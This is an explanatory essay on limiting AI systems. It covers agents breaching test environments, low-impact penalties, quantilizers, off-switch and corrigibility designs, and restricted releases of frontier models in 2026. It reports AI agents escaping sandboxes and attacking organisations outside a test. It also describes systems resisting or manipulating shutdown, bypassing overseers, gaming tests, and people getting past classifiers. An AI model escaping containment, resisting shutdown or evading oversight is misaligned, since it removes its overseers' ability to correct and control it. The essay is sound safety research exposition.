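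Configuration errors can't be the whole explanation. One may explain why Claude models could reach organisations outside the test, but breaking into three of them also took skill. OpenAI's search gives the clearest evidence. Engineers had already strengthened the environment, but the agents still found unknown weaknesses that were not mistakes in OpenAI's settings, including some in open-source software that other people use. The agents had been told to look for weaknesses, so the search shows what they can do, not what they would do unprompted. In the Hugging Face case, though, nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test.

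Configuration errors also become more dangerous as models become more capable. Suppose a company runs 1,000 training environments, and one of them contains an error that would let a model out. If the model has a 1% chance of finding and using the error, the company will probably never learn of it. If the next model has a 50% chance, a breach is as likely as not, even though the company's engineers are no more careless. An unnamed OpenAI security engineer quoted by InfoCom says that thousands of researchers build, change and test such environments. With that many people making changes, it would be surprising if there were never an error.

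The number of incidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies ran more agents in 2026, ran them for longer, and had good reason to look for breaches after July. They would have found more breaches even if the models hadn't improved. No developer has published how many opportunities its agents had to cause a breach, or how many of those they didn't take. Without those figures, nobody can tell how fast the risk per agent is rising.

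Opinions differ on what this means for stronger systems. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (September 2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, as writing that the companies "can't even align or control their AIs today". It also quotes Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, who thinks that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. The two views are compatible. If Mitchell is right, a system doesn't need general human ability to get past the limits its developers set, since skill with software is enough. This counts against the idea that boxing would work up to the human level and fail only afterwards.

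Isolation may still work despite these cases. Most of the failures involved systems with more connections than their developers intended, and the redesigned environment seems much harder to leave. But a boundary that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for this year's, so developers have to test it again with each new generation, using agents at least as capable as the ones inside.

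### What isolation costs

Disconnecting the computers altogether would be simpler, and many people have wondered why the companies don't do it. The OpenAI engineer complained that nearly every one of his posts drew five to ten comments telling him to unplug the models. He replied that training depends on many tools and resources, which the researchers keep changing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that cutting a data centre off from the internet would more or less mean moving the research teams into it, whether it was in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the added security would justify the burden for a company that did this alone. Its rivals would stay connected and work faster, and the outside world would still be exposed to their models.

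OpenAI's offline world is a compromise between these positions. The researchers stay where they are, and only the models lose their connection. OpenAI says that live access isn't necessary for training or for "most evaluation", which implies that some tests still need it. A stored copy also has drawbacks for training, because it goes out of date and nothing an agent does in it affects a real person or company. A model might behave well there because it has recognised the copy, then behave differently once it has live access.

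The same trade-off occurs in ordinary business. Luuk expects companies to want systems that can do many things without asking, and to gradually remove any approval step that slows them down. The firm with the bills will be tempted to let its system pay small invoices without approval, then larger ones, because in most weeks nothing goes wrong and somebody saves an hour. Each change might be reasonable on its own, but after a few years nobody may remember which permissions the task needed.

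Isolation during training also protects people only until the product is released. Many of OpenAI's recent models are meant to power agents such as Dots, which browse the web and use applications on a customer's behalf. An agent that books flights must reach the airline and pay for the ticket, so it cannot stay isolated once it is on sale, and its customers then have considerable influence over what it can reach.

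## Limits built into the system's aims

An agent that has to reach airlines and banks to do its job has enough access to do damage, but its developer can still try to shape how it uses that access. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, argue that developers should start with the system's aims in any case. They write that nobody fixes a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They think it unwise to build a system that is inclined to resist its makers and then rely on being able to stop it, because a system cleverer than its makers may get round limits they thought were secure.

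The complete form of motivation selection would give a system all the right values, but nobody knows how to write those down. Some researchers have tried the more modest approach of making a system aim for less influence, whatever its other aims. The system could be penalised for changing the world, avoid extreme plans, or let people switch it off. Each idea has a formula, but it is unclear whether the formulas would work in a large model, because developers shape such a model by rewarding its behaviour and can't write an aim directly into it.

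### A price for changing the world

A very powerful system with orders to filter the spam from one email account could do it by shutting down the internet. The obvious repair is to add exceptions to the goal, but the more the system can do, the more exceptions it needs. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, suggest leaving the goal crude and subtracting one general penalty:

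U = u − μR

The system maximizes u − μR, where u is its bounded score on the task, R is an unbounded measure of how much it changes the world, and μ sets how heavily that change counts. If u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing scores 0, the system will never choose a plan whose penalty μR exceeds 1, however well the plan would do the task.

Armstrong and Levinstein would have the system measure R by comparing the world with one in which nobody managed to turn it on. They would describe both worlds by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices in Shanghai. In one version, R is the largest difference the system makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. Nobody has to measure the facts, because the system only estimates how much its plans would change them. A system that seized resources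 on a large scale would change many of them at once.

Because R compares probabilities, it does not penalize accidental effects. For example, an AI might tip a very close election by giving a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits. Many other small events could also have tipped the election, so the breakfast made neither result noticeably more likely in advance, and its impact counts as low.

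The main difficulty is choosing μ. Designers could start with a value so high that the system does nothing and lower it until something useful happens, but nobody knows how wide the useful range is. Designers might lower μ a million times without effect, then skip over the safe settings to a dangerous one with the next step. There may not be any safe settings, because if people can see that the AI has done something, the news alone might affect research and economic policy in ways the AI could predict. Every visible action would then have a large impact.

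Armstrong and Levinstein offer some ways round this. The designers can exempt the system's message from the penalty, which discourages it from influencing the world by any other route. The message itself can still be as dangerous as an oracle's answer. A stranger proposal uses two systems, Alice and Bob, to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. Alice works out one coordinate and Bob the other, and each is penalised only for the impact it would have if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss, so giving a correct coordinate would change nothing and incur no penalty. Since both are in fact running, both give their coordinates and the laser hits. This works only if neither system can see that the other is running, which rules out most jobs in which systems move about and look at things.

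### Keeping other goals within reach

A list of a billion facts is hard to work with. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead measure impact by how much an action changes the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. Breaking a vase, for example, makes every goal that involves vases harder to reach. This measure is useful because the designer may have given the agent the wrong goal. An agent that keeps many goals within reach will probably keep the right one within reach too, even if nobody has written it down.

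The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, R₁, R₂ and so on. Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect under Rᵢ if it took action a in situation s and then did its best. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

reward with penalty = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

The scale is the total the agent could get from all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and λ sets how strict the penalty is. Suppose doing nothing leaves three goals worth 10, 10 and 20, and an action would leave them worth 10, 4 and 22. The changes are 0, 6 and 2, so the penalty is 8 and the scale is 40. With λ at 0.5, the agent's reward for the action falls by 0.5 × 8/40, or 0.1.

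Turner and colleagues tested this in five gridworlds, which are simple simulations laid out in squares. One contains a goal square worth one point and an off switch. The episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch by touching it. An ordinary learning agent disables the switch and collects the point. The penalised agent has no rule about switches, but it loses reward for changing its ability to reach 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. If it does nothing, it shuts down and can reach none of them. If it disables the switch, it can go on to pursue them all. The penalty for such a large change outweighs the point, so the agent lets the shutdown happen.

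In the other four worlds, the agent should avoid getting a crate stuck in a corner, bumping into a person, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt that will break it, and stopping a pallet that is on its way to somebody. The table shows which versions of the agent got the best outcome.

| Version of the agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner, no penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
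| Full method | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Compares with the starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Compares with a world where it never acted | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Penalises only losses of ability | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Compares values only one step ahead | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

An agent that compares everything with the starting state counts every change as its own effect, so it stops the pallet. An agent that instead compares everything with a world in which it never acted earns its reward for saving the vase, then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase broke in that other world. The full method avoids both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

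The version that penalises only losses of ability disables the off switch, because staying on doesn't reduce what it can do. An agent accepts correction in this world because the penalty also covers gains in ability, which makes the method relevant to influence as well as breakages. The agent also has to look far enough ahead. With the researchers' settings, an auxiliary goal that gives one point for every step the agent stays on should produce a penalty of 250 for disabling the switch. If the agent looks only one step ahead, it calculates a penalty of 1, because it could still disable the switch on the next step.

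The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough. Most goals evidently depend on much the same things, at least in worlds this small. Setting λ was also easier than Armstrong and Levinstein feared. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task by reaching the goal, so designers could start there and gradually lower it.

Harm that builds up from many small actions is harder to deal with. The agent compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment, so it ignores whatever it has already changed. If each of 1,000 small acts brings a reward of 0.02 and a penalty of 0.01, the agent will do them all, and nothing in the formula caps their total impact. Armstrong and Levinstein's version would cap it, since the task score has a maximum and R covers everything the system has done. But their version compares the result with a world where the system never ran, and a similar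 comparison led the agent to put the vase back. They also warn that many low-impact systems could together have a large impact. They suggest making each system indifferent to the others, but admit that this is a patch.

None of these results comes from a large model. The agents in the gridworlds learned a separate value for every situation, which isn't possible for a system that reads and writes text. The meaning of "doing nothing" is also less clear outside a gridworld. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway, for example, will crash. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) removes the need for the learned values by accepting any scoring function in their place. Its method also adjusts λ while the system runs to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This would suit errors that are tolerable if they happen occasionally, but a low long-run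 rate is not enough if the first bad outcome is a catastrophe.

### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

A penalised system still searches for the highest-scoring plan, and a strong enough search will find whatever the penalty failed to cover. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed searching less hard. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her design, the quantilizer, which starts with a trusted range of actions, such as those a person might take, and the probability of each. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the best fraction, q.

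Suppose a competent broker is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 trading plans, one of which would crash the market. The broker would choose that plan one time in 10,000. A quantilizer with q set at 0.01 keeps the 100 plans with the highest expected profit and picks one at random. If the disastrous plan is among them, the quantilizer picks it one time in 100. A system that maximises expected profit would pick it every time if it ranked first.

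The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted range. The quantilizer keeps actions whose probabilities add up to q and scales them up until they add up to 1, so it multiplies none of them by more than 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) ÷ q

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

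Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted range. If the trusted range carries a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster and q is 0.01, the quantilizer's risk is at most 1%. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that no other strategy that keeps to such a limit does better on the task.

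But a 1% risk of a real catastrophe is far too high. Reducing it to one in a million at the same q would require a trusted range with a risk of one in 100 million, and few human activities are known to be that safe.

The derivation also requires that the harm never be negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the bound can fail when actions have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Some brokers might do a lot of good that the profit score leaves out, such as warning clients off loans they can't repay. In the average over all brokers, this good could offset the damage that others do. A quantilizer that selects for profit might then drop the helpful brokers and keep the harmful ones, and the bound would not limit the resulting harm. If the hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the trusted range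 keeps a guarantee.

Carey tried the method on three small control tasks and games. In one, a pinball game, a program can score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table, which the designer doesn't want. Full optimisation produced such tricks in all three tasks, and quantilizers did better than it every time. But they clearly beat simple imitation of human players only in the task with a hopping robot. In the other two they did somewhat worse than imitation, including in pinball, the one task where the guarantee applied. Carey's programs only approximated the quantilizer in the theorem, because they had to learn the trusted range from a limited number of recorded games.

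### One choice or a thousand

The bound applies to a single choice, but agents make thousands, and over n choices the factor 1/q becomes (1/q)ⁿ. For example, a disaster might require three unusual actions in a row, each of which people take one time in 100. People would take all three one time in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could take the unusual action every time, if it scored well, and so cause the disaster with certainty, a million times the human rate.

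Risk also builds up over repeated choices, as it does over repeated rounds of oversight. If a quantilizer makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% risk, its total risk is 63%, compared with about 1% for people making 100 choices from the trusted range.

A quantilizer could instead choose once from the best 1% of complete plans, which brings the factor back to 100. It would then have to stick to its plan whatever happened, or choose among complete strategies that specify what to do in every case, and somebody would need a trusted range of those strategies. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops a version for repeated decisions and shows that a computer can find the right policy efficiently. However, it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the harm from other steps, which isn't true in the three-step disaster.

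*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the problem of where trusted ranges come from. People can record how humans do existing tasks, such as broking or pinball, but not work that nobody can do yet. The best 1% of human attempts at a problem may contain no solution, and a system that picks from them will be about as good as an unusually good person. This is reassuring if the aim is to limit the system's influence, but it removes much of the reason for building a superintelligence.

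Language models supply a trusted range of a sort, because they learn to predict what people write. *Explained simply quantilizers* mentions a simple way to approximate a quantilizer, by drawing N answers from the model and keeping the one with the highest score. An answer can't be chosen unless the model draws it, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was. This is the quantilizer's bound with N in place of 1/q. Developers also commonly penalise a model during training for drifting from its earlier version, but that penalty applies to the average drift, so it doesn't guarantee that kind of bound for each action.

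Something close to quantilization is therefore already possible in large models, but without the guarantee. That guarantee depends on the trusted range being safe, and a model trained on internet text can produce plenty of harmful text by itself.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects weaker optimisation for a more practical reason. It argues that this would make the system worse at planning and execution across the board, and that the added safety probably wouldn't justify the loss. It favours limiting how far ahead training encourages a system to plan. For example, a programming agent that writes the tests for a piece of software before the software itself has a reason to write easy ones if developers reward it for passing them at the end. Under short-sighted training, developers reward each step only according to whether an overseer approves of it, regardless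 of what happens later. The paper cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this prevented such multi-step cheating in language-model agents. That is better evidence about large models than there is for the quantilizer, though the method depends on overseers who can tell a good step from a bad one.

### Why an off switch is hard to add

The penalty and the quantilizer both limit a system while it runs. People also want to be able to stop it, but the power-seeking theorem suggests that most aims give a capable system some reason to prevent that. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that avoiding shutdown leads to taking over only if the system regards disempowering everybody as necessary for staying on. But a system that merely hid from its operators would still be a problem.

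Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. For the special case of a shutdown button, they want a utility function that meets five conditions:

1. The system shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
3. It doesn't press the button itself or get others to press it.
4. Any systems it builds also obey shutdown commands.
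5. Otherwise it does its normal job.

A fixed reward for shutting down on command does not work. If the reward is too small, the system prefers to keep running and has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If the reward is too large, the system has a reason to get people to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Stuart Armstrong's idea was to set the reward so that the system is indifferent. Let Uₙ be the utility of the normal job and Uₛ a utility that favours shutting down. The system gets Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ + f if somebody does, where

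f = E[Uₙ, if nobody presses] − E[Uₛ, if somebody presses]

E is the expected value. The adjustment f makes up for everything the system expects to lose, so the system expects the same utility whether or not the press happens and won't give up even a little utility to change the chance of a press.

The adjustment can give the system a reason to press its own button. Suppose the system gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. Before the toss, it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility if nobody presses is 10, and the adjustment gives the system 10 after tails as well. The system therefore expects 10 instead of 5 and builds the arm. A system that couldn't reach its own button might do damage whenever it was unlucky, to make people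 press it.

Indifference also fails the condition about other systems. Soares and colleagues imagined the system running a building site and writing software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button, but it wouldn't accept even a slight inconvenience to do this, because the adjustment fully compensates it for whatever happens after a press. They concluded that no known utility function met all five conditions.

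### A system that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is. It can act straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. If the person knows what she wants, the robot can learn from her decision, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

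Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to a person and probability 0.4 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot asks her first and she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a faultless person is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

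People do make mistakes. If she judges wrongly with probability e, she allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, and asking is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This falls to zero when e reaches about 0.43. Beyond that point the robot does better by switching itself off, which poses little danger. The result is less reassuring when the robot is more confident that the action is good. The next table changes only the probability the robot gives to the action being good and keeps the payoffs the same.

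| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a faultless person | Error rate at which asking stops paying | What the robot does beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts without asking |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 10% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |

A robot that is 99% confident can gain at most 0.2 by asking, because the person would hardly ever have a reason to stop it. If she is wrong more than about one time in 50, her mistakes lose the robot more than that, and it bypasses her. In Bowman and colleagues' trial, people using an AI assistant got about a quarter of the exam questions wrong. If an overseer were wrong that often, a robot that was 80% sure would still benefit from asking, but one that was 95% sure would not.

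Sometimes the robot is right to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot behaves the same way when its confidence is misplaced. As systems come to know more than their overseers, they will probably become more confident and have better grounds for doubting the people who check them, and both changes give them less reason to consult those people.

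Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with no idea what people wanted couldn't pick an action worth proposing. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

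Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty doesn't help if the system is learning the wrong thing. Designers might tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whatever that involves, and expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The system might then study which drugs produce the most satisfaction and resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out. It would be uncertain about the details of its goal, but not about whether the designers had defined that goal correctly.

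### When the overseer knows something the system doesn't

Later work has made the game more realistic. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the person send signals about her preferences and make her imperfectly rational in several ways. They again find that a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she values.

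*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows, more troublingly, that skipping the question can be best even when the person reasons without error. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. Her assistant doesn't know that, but it knows whether the code it has obtained fits the old system or the new one. Running new code on the old system crashes the computer, which counts as a loss of 5.

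To illustrate with invented values for the other outcomes, suppose old code is worth +3 on the old system and −2 on the new one, new code is worth +6 on the new system, and every combination is equally likely. If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has. She refuses on the old system, where the average is −1, and agrees on the new one, where it is +2, so always asking is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, she knows that any question is about new code and agrees only on the new system. The average rises to 1.75, so an assistant acting in her interest will sometimes run code without asking her.

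If the assistant could tell her which code it had, always asking would be worth 2.25, and the problem would disappear. A file-deletion program could do that in one sentence, but a system whose reasons are beyond its overseer's understanding may have no way to explain them to her, and it could honestly conclude that her approval adds nothing.

All of this describes idealised players. A large language model doesn't come with a set of probabilities about its user's wishes that a developer can inspect and adjust to give it the right amount of doubt. A developer can train a model to ask before taking risky steps, but the theorem can't be used to explain why the model asks or to predict when it will stop asking.

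### Newer designs for accepting shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked on an approach to the problem that doesn't rely on doubt. The agent has preferences only between histories of the same length. In a coin-collecting game, it would prefer three coins to two if both games lasted ten moves, but would have no preference between a ten-move game and a five-move one. It therefore has no reason to give up coins to lengthen the game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way, using a reward that discourages them from always choosing the same length. In gridworlds containing buttons that extended the game, the agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length and chose between lengths almost evenly at random.

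An operator might not be pleased with a system that delays its shutdown half the time because it has no preference. The design is meant to make the system unwilling to spend effort on a delay, and real delays usually take some effort. It is much less certain that an agent that learned this by collecting a few coins would still behave this way in a job lasting weeks.

Goldstein (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposes a system whose final goal is its own shutdown. If it escaped its operators' control, it would shut itself down, so its escape would work as a tripwire. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system has a reason to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein considers this less serious than it sounds. Operators could easily comply, but they would get little work out of a system they had to switch off every time it threatened them.

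Others have tried to prove that an agent can meet the original conditions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a layer to the agent's reward that lets people change the agent's goals, tests this layer in several toy universes, and proves that it works in a wider class of them. The proof assumes that the universe allows the agent to keep its reward function intact.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single utility function with several, ranked in strict order of priority. Deferring to people comes first, and the system's ordinary task comes last. Another of the functions favors low impact and is a version of attainable utility preservation. Nayebi proves that the agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything. For longer periods, and for agents that create other agents,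 he proves only a limit on the probability of breaking a safety condition. That limit depends on how accurately the system has learned each value and how well it plans.

In theory, this deals with the building-site problem, which the indifference method couldn't do. The remaining weakness is in how the system learns what counts as deference. Its average error may be small while it is still badly wrong in a few unusual situations, and a powerful planner might find those situations because they score well. Nayebi accepts that the difficulty has moved from hidden incentives to the quality of the data and the tests. That is progress, since developers know how to work on data and tests, but they would have to do it well for situations that only the system can foresee.

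Developers of large models have so far relied mostly on rules, examples and feedback to make them accept correction, rather than on any of these utility functions. Some large models have interfered with shutdown in experiments, and *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes such tests easier to run by inserting a shutdown request at any chosen point in a recording of an agent's work. A model that complies has shown that it responds well to a request, but the five conditions also require it, among other things, to leave the shutdown button alone before any request is made and to ensure that the agents it has started also stop.

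## Limits on who may use or copy the system

A system that reliably accepted correction might accept it from whoever was running it, including someone who stole it. Developers therefore also restrict who can use their systems and, above all, who can have a copy. These limits mainly guard against people who would misuse a system, and do much less to stop a system from misbehaving on its own.

### A service instead of a copy

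A model's trained parameters, called its weights, are stored in a file, and a developer that releases an open-weight model lets anyone copy that file. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the alternative, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through a service. The paper compares this kind of access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

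The developer then needs two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those rules by retraining the model or building their own version. Without them, use controls achieve little, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

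Publishing only part of a system doesn't solve this. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. The chatbot couldn't reply without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a working system. Shevlane concludes that no amount of partial disclosure limits people to beneficial uses.

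A developer that offers a model as a service can refuse requests, log them, change the rules and cut users off. Users lose the freedom to inspect and adapt the model, though the developer could restore some of this freedom, for example by running an outside researcher's tests on the weights and returning the results. Some products, such as self-driving cars, need a local copy because they can't depend on a good connection. Developers can encrypt such a copy or make it hard to retrain, but Shevlane calls this an uphill struggle.

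In practice there are several grades of access:

| Grade | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Change or stop anything | A model in training |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer has approved | Refuse, log and withdraw, knowing who each user is | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Public use with restrictions | Anyone with an account | Refuse, log and withdraw, knowing less about each user | Claude Fable 5 |
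| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Very little, since nobody can recall the copies | Kimi K2.7 |

### The restricted releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to use them first.

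About 50 organisations got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price for use after that. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, working in fields such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access.

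Anthropic then tried to separate the model's general usefulness from its most dangerous skill. On 9 June it released the same underlying model to trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, and to the public as Fable 5. The public version came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still find little of use. It also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, CyberScoop reported.

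Blocking by content alone is expensive, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It will stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. In cybersecurity, moreover, a defender and an attacker may send exactly the same request. It helps to know who is asking, and Anthropic's programme for security professionals has asked this in more detail since 6 October, when it introduced three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

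| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

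Individuals must show a government photo ID. Organisations that want either of the upper tiers must carry out background checks and use devices they control. Even the top tier forbids extortion, election interference and physical damage.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI judged that the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model soon, but Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cybersecurity features. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name them.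 On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, also with restricted initial access.

The restrictions on the public version of Astra were better than its predecessor's but incomplete. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to get round them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. Repeated attempts make it more likely that a prohibited request gets through, but they also give the developer more chances to notice the user. The developer therefore needs logs and the power to cut people off, in addition to the restrictions.

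### The US ban on foreign access

Three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government decided that Anthropic's own limits weren't enough. On 12 June, it ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

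The US government issued a directive to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was narrow, that other public models could do the same work, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

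On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless work more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models so that officials could test them before release. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

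The episode is good evidence that a provider can withdraw a service. Within about a day, Anthropic disabled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, which nobody could have done if the weights had been published. But withdrawal is imprecise when a provider knows its customers only by their accounts. An order about foreigners cut off Americans too, and it did not affect other models that, according to Anthropic, could do the same things.

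### How long the head start lasts

Restricting a system's release limits access to its abilities only until someone else offers them without restrictions. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the gap on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. By Epoch's figure, open-weight models should have matched it by 7 August. The Institute's range runs from 7 August to 7 November. Anthropic was a little more optimistic. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

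These dates are hard to check against what open models could do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. In June, less than three months after the Mythos announcement, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the Amazon report, and produced the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. But Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, also produced the demonstration, so the task was too easy to show that open models had caught up with Mythos.

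Open models still seemed to be some way behind the newest closed ones in September. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, which Astra and Fable 5.1 had led with 53 earlier that month. These scores don't show whether any open model had reached Mythos Preview's April level, since both leaders were newer and the index doesn't test hacking. OpenAI described very similar abilities in its closed model Astra on 1 September, just under five months after Anthropic's announcement, and from then on the restriction depended on two companies' choices.

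So the head start seems to be a matter of months, and its value depends on how defenders use them. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now confirming, reporting and repairing them. If defenders find 5,000 flaws a month and repair 3,000, after four months they will have repaired 12,000 and know about 8,000 that are still open. They would still be much better off than if attackers had started on the same day.

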